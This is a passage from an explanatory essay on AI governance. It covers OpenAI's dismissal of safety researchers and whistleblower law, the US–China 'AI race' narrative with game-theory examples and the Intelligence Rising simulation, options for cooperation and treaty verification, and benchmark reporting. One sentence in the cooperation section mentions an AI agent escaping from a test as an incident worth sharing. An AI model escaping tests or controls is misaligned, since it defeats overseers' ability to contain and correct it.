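Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three safety researchers "for prioritizing safety" over its near-term corporate interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The public evidence doesn't settle this. All three had posted in September about safety or the pace of AI development, but the timing doesn't prove retaliation, and OpenAI's general description of misconduct doesn't rule it out. Either way, the dismissals could frighten the remaining staff. If they don't know what Korbak did wrong, their safest course is to tell an outside evaluator as little as possible.

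The law might not have helped him. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It apparently doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. British law overrides gagging clauses for some disclosures in the public interest, but an objection to a lawful military contract may not qualify. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, but their request doesn't give employees any rights.

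### Who gave the staff a mandate?

Google's engineers are unelected, and they are hardly typical citizens, since AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in 2018, according to figures Belfield cites. The engineers who sign letters may not be typical of engineers either. During the Pentagon dispute, Altman said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. The same objection applies to a thousand employees who try to stop an elected government from buying software.

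Staff can reply that nobody elected their managers either, and that refusing to do a job is different from making policy. This reply is convincing when the government can hire someone else, as it did after Maven. It is less convincing when the staff are irreplaceable and so have the most power, because their refusal then decides the matter for everybody.

Disclosure is easier to defend because an employee who reveals a hidden contract term or an unreported accident leaves the decision to voters and legislators, who can't act on what they don't know. The researchers dismissed by OpenAI asked the company to let outside auditors work inside it and to keep its models in a form people can still monitor. OpenAI says it agrees with both requests.

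## What harm can the idea of an AI race do?

Several Cambridge researchers think the race narrative, which presents AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win, can do harm even if it is false. The Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in 2026 complained that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, and countries can have the same fear.

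### Talking about a race, running one and winning it

In 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined what could go wrong if people only talked about a race, if one started, and if somebody won it.

Talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing. A society needs time to discuss how it wants to use a powerful technology, and people who believe they are in a race will see that discussion as a delay. Talk of a race also encourages hostility and may persuade a rival to start racing. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a later paper in Cambridge's repository, adds that the American version of the race story relies on anti-Chinese racial rhetoric, which can itself hurt people.

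An actual race would reward developers for cutting corners on safety and governance. It could also make conflict more likely, for example if a government that expected to lose sabotaged the leader's data centres.

Winning the race also carries risks. The winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. Everyone else would then depend on the winner's goodwill, even if its AI worked perfectly.

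Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI as a shared priority for global good. They also noted that countries everywhere would use AI where failures could be dangerous, which gives them a reason to cooperate on safety. These framings might help prevent a race, but they are less likely to stop one already under way, because a government with good evidence that its rival is racing won't be reassured by this language.

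### How a belief can make both sides less careful

This example uses invented numbers. An American and a Chinese developer are equally close to a very powerful model, and each can test its model for ten months or for two. The first to release gets a prize worth 100, and they split it if they release together. Ten months of testing removes all risk of an accident. Two months leaves a 30% chance of an accident in which the developer loses 200, for an average loss of 60. A developer that comes second also loses 50, because it expects the winner to dominate it.

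The table shows what one developer gets on average.

| | Rival tests for ten months | Rival tests for two months |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for ten months | 50 | −50 |
| Developer tests for two months | 40 | −10 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival is rushing. Ten months of testing is worth 50(1 − *q*) − 50*q*, or 50 − 100*q*. Two months is worth 40(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 40 − 50*q*. The longer test is worth more as long as *q* is below 0.2.

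Suppose each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is rushing. Both test for ten months and get 50. Then alarming newspaper advertisements raise both estimates to 30%, although neither side has changed its plans. Each now expects 20 from the long test and 25 from the short one, so both rush and get −10, and each side's spies can now correctly report that the other is rushing. The chance of at least one accident rises from zero to 51%, assuming the two risks are independent.

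In the earlier example based on Askell and colleagues' work, cutting corners was the better choice whatever the rival did, so beliefs about the rival made no difference. Here they decide the outcome, but only because coming second brings an extra loss of 50. Without that loss, the long test would be worth 50 − 50*q*, which is always 10 more than the short one. So in this example, believing that a rival is racing does harm only when combined with the belief that losing would be a disaster.

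*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal analysis of technology races between states, also finds that hostility matters. In its model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. A very hostile state that is close behind will cut corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This suggests that keeping a very hostile rival slightly behind may not make AI safer.

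Models like these show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives a more concrete warning, that arms-race thinking is weakening long-established engineering standards that would rule out many AI systems as too unsafe for military use. An army that adopts such systems to keep up with a rival could end up weaker.

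### Two American mistakes about nuclear weapons

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl looked for precedents. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles and might use its lead for blackmail or a surprise attack, so the United States rushed to build its own. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The army and navy had doubted the "missile gap", but officials sidelined them and kept the real figures secret for years. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

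The other case is the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who pushed for an American bomb feared that Germany would get one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, because his advisers expected it to take three or four years and he needed the resources elsewhere. The American project took 0.4% of the country's GDP in 1944, and its secrets helped the Soviet Union to build a bomb sooner. Germany surrendered two months before the first American test, but the project continued.

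Belfield and Ruhl don't blame the scientists for starting, given what they knew in 1942, and they say that some rushed weapons programmes are justified. American intelligence has also underestimated a rival, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before the CIA expected it. The two cases are evidence that sincere, intelligent people can be wrong about a race and speed up a dangerous technology as a result. Neither is an example of a belief that made itself true, because the American bomb project didn't cause a German one.

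A rival's progress in AI may be especially easy to misjudge. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who has pointed out that a country can fake AI progress fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match an ability that doesn't exist. This worry has weakened a little since 2022 because Chinese developers publish many of their best models. Americans can test these models directly, which they could never do with a Soviet missile, but they can't learn China's intentions that way.

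### Who promoted the race in Washington

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors posted *When the Chips Are Down*, a preprint that traces how American technology companies and investors used the race narrative to argue for policies including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One co-author set out much of this history in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

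In 2017, the year of China's plan, Sam Altman reportedly sought billions of dollars from the American government for OpenAI, warning intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

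Under President Biden, the argument shifted towards AGI. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT appeared, some officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. The administration focused on denying China advanced chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in a widely read 2024 essay, arguing that the survival of the free world was at stake and calling for a trillion-dollar building programme. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

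Opponents of regulation have also used the race narrative. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed it partly because it overlooked smaller models, so the campaign may have had less influence than its slogan suggests.

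Under President Trump, officials have used the same narrative to support nearly the opposite policy on chips. Several doubt that AGI is close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning the race as having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad, and Nvidia agrees. Because the race narrative can be used to justify either withholding chips or selling them, it gives a government little help in choosing between the two.

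OpenAI's submission to the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. OpenAI cited Chinese competition as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Looser copyright rules would also help OpenAI against American authors, who are not its competitors in AI. Anthropic and Google also stressed international competition in their submissions, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

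*Big Tech always gets its way with this White House*, a Bloomberg column reprinted in BusinessWorld in December 2025, compared two of the tech industry's causes. Sacks was defending an attempt to override state AI laws, arguing that the laws would help China to "race ahead". Meanwhile, the industry had successfully lobbied against a clause in a defence bill that would have made Nvidia serve American customers before foreign ones.

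These examples are good evidence that companies find the race narrative useful. They don't show how much the narrative achieved, because *When the Chips Are Down* traces a history and doesn't compare lobbying campaigns that mentioned China with similar ones that didn't. The assumption was at least common outside the companies' publicity. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the shared beliefs. This includes the view that American companies promote the country's values by building AI.

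Two of the preprint's four authors write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer discloses this and scrutinizes its funder too, listing it among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. But Coefficient Giving also funds a great deal of AI safety work, and a story about industry using China to defeat safety laws suits that cause. The quoted statements are mostly public, so readers can check them, though it is harder to check how they were selected.

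### What players did in a simulated race

Nobody has been close to building very powerful AI, so a history of lobbying can't show how people behave in that position. Researchers at CSER and elsewhere have tried to simulate it with a role-play game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Ross Gruetzemacher was a research affiliate at CSER.

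Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and how to divide its AI research. It can keep either choice secret. Every team commits before it knows what the others will do, and a facilitator then decides the results. If a team reaches the most advanced level of AI, a roll of the dice usually determines whether the system is safe, and safety research improves the odds.

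When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then often neglected it themselves until the end. In almost all the games, facilitators explicitly offered teams the choice of delaying the final system because of imminent safety concerns. No team ever took it, even though many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so. Some teams paused at an earlier stage, and those games tended to go better.

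Races between companies usually drew in their governments. Chinese companies and the Chinese government often acted as one team, while American companies cooperated with Washington but were more likely to deceive it. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, often with hacking and sometimes with military force. Players seemed to fear that a rival with such AI would rule them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore came to think it critical to promise autonomy to both democratic and non-democratic states. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party then secretly broke the agreement.

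These results prove little about real governments and companies. The rules assume that AI advances quickly, and the designers, who describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. Players could therefore be expected to race. The three facilitators who reported the results had also helped to design the game, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were educated Europeans and North Americans, so the finding that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States reflects how Western players imagine China.

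The refusal to delay is more interesting, because the rules allowed a delay and the facilitator offered one. But the game was about to end, so the players had no future to protect, whereas a real chief executive who released a dangerous system would have to live with the consequences.

### Which came first, the rivalry or the rhetoric?

Rivalry between the United States and China may produce the talk of an AI race, rather than the talk producing the rivalry. China published its 2017 AI plan before most of the American warnings. Nor did American companies invent the R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

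Many people also warn about China for reasons that have nothing to do with selling AI. The American Enterprise Institute points to a House committee's hearing on Chinese theft of American AI and to a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, worry about China's influence over international rules. Even if such people are wrong about a race to AGI, they may be right to fear how China's government would use powerful AI. Transformer accepts that some people who promote the race narrative sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns.

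Belief in an AI race can be dangerous even when it is sincere. The physicists who feared a German bomb were sincere, and in the two-developer example it makes no difference whether the advertisements were honest. Motives do affect the remedy, because journalists and legislators can expose companies that exaggerate the race to win contracts, but exposing lobbyists won't reduce a real threat.

Comparing dates could help show whether rivalry or commercial interest drives the rhetoric. If it is rivalry, warnings should increase after Chinese advances, even when no important bill or contract is pending. If it is commercial interest, they should increase before votes and contract awards, even in months when nothing notable happens in China. The known examples include both patterns, and nobody seems to have counted them systematically.

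Another test is whether people keep their view of China when it costs them money. The best-known companies offer little evidence on this. Nvidia opposes export controls that would cost it sales. Anthropic supports controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, and Babic and Wong (2026) accuse its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of stoking an arms-race narrative. His position is consistent with both sincere fear and self-interest. Internal emails would be better evidence, particularly if they showed executives repeating a claim about China after their own analysts had rejected it.

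Neither test would show that the narrative makes developers less careful, which is the most serious harm that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described. Researchers would need to know whether companies shorten their safety tests after a scare about China by more than ordinary competition between American companies would explain. Auditors with dated test records could find out. The designers of Intelligence Rising could also run a cheap experiment by giving half of their groups a briefing that describes a race and the other half the same facts without the word "race".

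The effect on China is harder to study from outside. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. One small sign of this is a Chinese reaction to the AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American specialist on China's technology policy, was in Shanghai for an AI conference around the time the plan came out, and told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

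## What room is there for the United States and China to cooperate on AI?

The United States can be more careful in developing AI if China isn't racing to build AGI, because slowing down would be less likely to give China the lead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks China isn't racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that the story of a race with China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He made the same case that year with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, in a Wire China article titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

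### What the Chinese government has planned

The AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of China's AI strategy, aims to spread AI through ordinary industries, mainly to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. According to Transformer, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country can benefit enormously from electricity without having been the first to generate it, so officials who think of AI this way have less reason to worry about who develops advanced AI first.

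The Chinese government doesn't seem to be paying for a race either. A state project to build AGI would need a lot of computing power under one management, and Transformer found no concerted attempt to pool it. In 2024 an American commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI to Congress, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese equivalent. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and think today's methods probably won't be enough to reach it.

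Chinese companies also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) puts American technology companies' planned spending on AI at more than $800 billion a year and describes China's building programme as a fraction of that size. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies do business in China, so he knows the industry first-hand but may be inclined to favour trade.

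Small budgets are ambiguous evidence of whether China is pursuing AGI, because a country that can't get enough advanced chips will spend less on them either way. China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip is stronger evidence. After the US government allowed sales to China, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval before buying, and Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold by spring 2026. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably take the chips. China might be refusing them to build up Huawei for a longer contest, but that would not match the sprint to AGI that American politicians describe.

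China has also set up institutions for AI safety. In 2024 its leaders proposed an oversight system for AI security. In February 2025, leading Chinese AI scientists and policy specialists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced a governance plan that called for global technical standards and for AI to be safe and controllable. These steps contradict the claim that people in China hardly discuss the risks, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say American policymakers often hear. However, plans and associations don't prove that anyone is careful in practice.

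### Signs that point the other way

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba's chief executive called this the company's primary objective. The paper also lists two signs of interest from the Chinese state: a planned investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI and robotics, and reports that officials had warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, partly for fear they might be pressed for secrets.

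China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer calls this wording cautious and points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like an end goal. Still, the AI+ Initiative didn't mention AGI, so including it in the five-year plan is at least a small change.

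Even among Chinese scientists who want AGI, some favor a different approach from the American one. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think a truly general AI would need a body to act in the physical world.

Graylin says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, and he uses this to argue that export controls are failing. A gap that small also makes China's official intentions matter less, because an American company with a Chinese competitor ten weeks behind will feel pressure to hurry even if the Chinese government cares only about using AI in factories.

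As of December 2026, the claim that China isn't racing fits its government well but some of its companies badly. Much of the evidence comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer article, but others agree. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, concludes that no such race is under way. In October 2026, they and Matthew Rendall wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China wasn't obviously behaving as if it wanted to win one, "at any rate in public". They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

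The situation could change quickly, because the Chinese state can direct private companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake. According to Graylin, it recently pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. It could likewise order them to pool their computing power.

### Misunderstanding or clashing values?

Ó hÉigeartaigh was working on cooperation with people in China well before ChatGPT's release. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) drew on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. Its five authors came from Cambridge, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University, among other institutions.

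The paper argues that more of the difficulty China and the West have in agreeing on rules for AI comes from misunderstandings, and less from conflicting values, than people suppose. One of its examples is China's 2017 AI plan, which American commentators often cite as proof of a race. According to the workshop's participants, the original text says that China should become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center", which helped make the goal sound like a threat. Eric Schmidt told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industries of AI.

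Other misunderstandings were factual. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Western journalists described China's social credit system as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens, when it was a patchwork of separate schemes, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores. Westerners also assumed that Chinese regulators didn't care about data privacy, although the regulators banned 100 apps in 2019 for breaking privacy rules. Chinese observers also made mistakes, such as treating the United States as typical of the whole West and missing Europe's stricter privacy laws.

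These examples are convincing, but they don't explain the whole rivalry. An American official who read every Chinese document in a perfect translation might still not want China's army to have the best chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements remain, including over the individual's relationship to the state and the links between civilian and military research. They also admit that their paper doesn't analyse power and political tension in detail, which is a large omission for this subject.

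Where values really do differ, the paper recommends agreeing on practice first, as Stix and Maas later did for the dispute between people focused on AI's near-term problems and those focused on its long-term ones. For example, Buddhist and Western philosophers disagree about the place of human beings in the cosmos but can support the same human rights. Countries may also reasonably want different rules for AI in hospitals, but they need common rules for automated weapons that could escalate a conflict faster than people can react.

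Critics worry, as Stix and Maas did, about empty rules and fragile agreements. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule is more durable when several traditions support it for their own reasons. That is plausible for a precise rule, but less so for a word like "controllable". An American engineer might take it to mean that people can switch the system off, while a Chinese censor might take it to mean that the system won't discuss Tiananmen Square.

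The recommendations are modest and mostly addressed to academics. Universities should set up joint research projects and exchange programmes for young researchers, translate important documents properly, and move the big AI conferences between continents so that visa rules don't always exclude the same people. The hope is that a community of experts could eventually influence governments, as arms control specialists did during the Cold War.

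Few people outside universities noticed the paper. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott called it "fairly remarkable" and was surprised by how little attention it had received. The collaboration continued for a while, and *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023) describes a series that Cambridge supported from 2019 to 2022. But the United States later restricted exports to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the paper's announcement lists among the institutions behind it.

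### What the two governments have done so far

At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, China, the United States and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration. They warned that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva the following May but announced no agreement.

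The most concrete result came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to check whether the other was complying. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to automate part of a retaliatory launch, and a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might want something similar.

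In the same month, the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes without a Chinese member. China had no single equivalent body at the time, but it remained outside the network after the new association appeared three months later. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the exclusion made cooperation less likely.

American politicians who favour cooperation also take a risk at home. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. About a week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, led by Bessent.

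The two presidents held a summit in May, but on 2 June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) still saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" and described the superpowers as being in a barely controlled race. In talks in July, according to Reuters, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, but the American agencies still made their accusations public in September. In October, Rendall and his co-authors recommended that governments invite Chinese experts to existing forums on AI safety, calling this an important first step. China had already attended the Bletchley summit three years earlier, so this does not represent much progress.

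### Would an American lead be safer?

Many people in Washington would say that slow progress in these talks doesn't matter, because the safest outcome is for the United States to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in a 2024 essay. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and he feared that a dictatorship could use it to stay in power indefinitely. He argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to make the system safe. It could then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted limits on its own AI.

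Advocates of an American lead also tend to think that relying on cooperation is naive. A government could sign an agreement and carry on in secret, perhaps more easily in a country without a free press. An essay for Australia's Lowy Institute goes further and argues that nuclear-style deterrence can't stop a race to AGI. Both governments may know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. This fear explains why they might race, but it is hardly a reason to want a race. Sarah Kreps is more optimistic. In RAND's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable.

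Rendall and his co-authors raise several objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States might lose the race. If it seemed likely to win, China might attack before it did, or provoke a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in Washington. And a lead helps safety only if the country that holds it is willing to give up some of it to work on safety. They doubt the Trump administration would be willing to do that. Players of Intelligence Rising were also unwilling.

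The American lead may also be too short to leave time for safety work. According to another Lowy Institute essay, Chinese laboratories are likely to follow soon after any American breakthrough. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If the lead in AI were two or three months, a company that paused for ten weeks to fix a safety problem would lose most or all of it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. The case assumes that the first country to build it could defeat every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. If so, the others would have good reason to bomb or hack that country's data centres before it finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat China's army would be as dangerous to the United States as losing to China. And whoever did control the system would have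 enough power over Americans to end democracy at home.

They allow some exceptions to the first danger, such as a rival that doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. That exception could matter a great deal, because if Chinese leaders are as sceptical of AGI as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report, the United States might race for some time without alarming them. But if it also tells the world that the winner will dominate everyone, it can't assume that everyone in Beijing will disbelieve it.

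The argument is also aimed only at people who believe in a decisive advantage. Someone who wants American companies to lead because they will earn more money can accept all of it and still want them to lead. Katzke and Futerman say that seeking a general technological lead needn't involve a race to superintelligence.

If China isn't racing, the United States could also be more careful on its own, which is simpler than an agreement because no one else has to consent. It would give up some of its lead over companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

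### Small agreements and a treaty

People who call for cooperation with China can mean anything from exchanging accident reports to banning the training of larger models. These proposals require very different amounts of trust.

| Proposal | What each country gives up | What it needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about incidents | Some embarrassment, and hints about its models | Whether the other is leaving out the worst cases |
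| Sharing safety methods | Part of its advantage in making reliable products | Very little, since it can test the methods itself |
| Red lines, such as human control of nuclear weapons | An option that it may not want anyway | Military systems that nobody will let it inspect |
| A treaty limiting the development of frontier AI | Its chance of getting far ahead | Every large data centre, and perhaps smaller ones later |

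Sharing safety methods looks like the most promising form of cooperation. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a powerful AI, so each has a selfish reason to help the other avoid it. Rendall and his co-authors cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a lock doesn't improve a missile's performance, while a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product or weapon.

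Incident reports would be useful even if they were incomplete. If an American company published how its agent escaped from a test, a Chinese laboratory could immediately check its own tests for the same flaw. OpenAI already publishes some cases, so this kind of exchange could start without a diplomatic agreement.

Red lines are harder to make precise. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, AI scientists proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Two governments could endorse that and still disagree about whether a particular model had crossed the line. They could also choose a line that suits them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues noted in 2020 that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons in battle but not on developing or producing them.

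A treaty would depend much more on inspection. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to. The earlier example of an American and a Chinese developer choosing how long to test their models was one such dilemma. Katzke and Futerman want the two countries to agree not to pursue superintelligence. Graylin, who uses a similar game called the stag hunt, wants them to concentrate on practical uses of AI first and pursue superintelligence together once they understand it better.

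To see how good the inspectors would have to be, suppose that keeping the treaty is worth 50 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 100, and getting caught is worth −50. If *d* is the probability of getting caught, cheating is worth 100(1 − *d*) − 50*d*, or 100 − 150*d*, on average. Keeping the treaty is worth more whenever *d* is above one third. Inspectors who catch half of all violations would therefore deter a government that weighs its options this way.

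Inspections might not be good enough to reassure a rival. If there is a 10% chance that the other government will cheat anyway, and inspectors miss half of all violations, there is a 5% chance that it will build superintelligence in secret. Inspectors would have to catch 90% of violations to reduce that to 1%. A country that believes the winner will dominate it forever may consider even 1% too high, but it should compare that figure with its chance of losing an open race, which is probably much larger.

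Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and wouldn't be part of the ordinary economy. That separation seems less likely now that the most advanced models are also commercial products. Rendall and his co-authors add that better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. In that case, a treaty might give people time to make superintelligence safe, but it wouldn't prevent superintelligence permanently.

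The two governments would also have to agree on how dangerous AI is. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. Chinese officials who think of AI as something like electricity, and don't expect anyone to build a superintelligence, have little reason to let foreign inspectors into their data centres to prevent one.

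## What is wrong with how AI test results are reported?

Auditors, regulators and customers often judge an AI system by its benchmark scores. A score of 90% usually means the system got 90% of a fixed set of questions right, and developers seldom publish which 10% it got wrong. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that this omission makes it very hard to tell where a system is safe to use.

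The article appeared in *Science*. Five of its 16 authors worked at CFI: Ryan Burnell, John Burden, Lucy Cheke, Danaja Rutar and José Hernández-Orallo. Only Burden and Hernández-Orallo also listed CSER as an affiliation.

### Averages and missing answers

Burnell and colleagues complained that an average score doesn't show where a system fails. One of their examples is software that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A test on only lighter-skinned faces would have given the same software a much higher score.

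Averages also rely on judgments about how much each task matters, which nobody has defended. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has more than 200 tasks, and a simple average gives a task about understanding sports as much weight as one about cause and effect.

Burnell and colleagues also complained that researchers rarely release instance-level results, meaning a system's output and score on each test item. Without them, outsiders have to accept the average or pay to run the whole test again. The paper cites a 2018 analysis, from before ChatGPT, rather than a new survey. That analysis found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

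They blame incentives for much of this. Researchers gain prestige by topping leaderboards, conferences limit the length of papers, and most papers are about a new technique rather than the test results. Some researchers also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or use their data to publish first.

The article makes four recommendations, in this order:

1. Researchers should break down results by any feature of the problem that affects performance, or that they suspect does, and explain how they calculated their averages.
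2. People who design benchmarks should test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and label each item with its features.
3. Researchers should release all recorded results for each system on each item.
4. They should also release information about the items, including the correct answers and the labels.

### Two systems that both score 90%

Suppose a hospital tests two systems on 1,000 questions about drug doses, 900 about adults and 100 about children. Each system gets 90% of the questions right. System A makes its mistakes at random, while System B gets nearly all the questions about children wrong.

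| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 1,000 questions | 90% | 90% |
| 900 questions about adults | 90% (810 right) | 99.4% (895 right) |
| 100 questions about children | 90% (90 right) | 5% (5 right) |
| Individual answers | The mistakes have no visible pattern | Most wrong answers give a child the adult dose |

The average gives the hospital no reason to prefer either system. The breakdown by age shows that System B is much better for adults, which makes it the better choice if a pharmacist handles every child. System A is wrong about one patient in ten regardless of age, so someone has to check all of its answers. A children's hospital would make the opposite choice, because System B would be wrong 95% of the time.

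The average also depends on the mix of questions. If half of them had been about children, System A would still have scored about 90%, but System B would have scored 52%.

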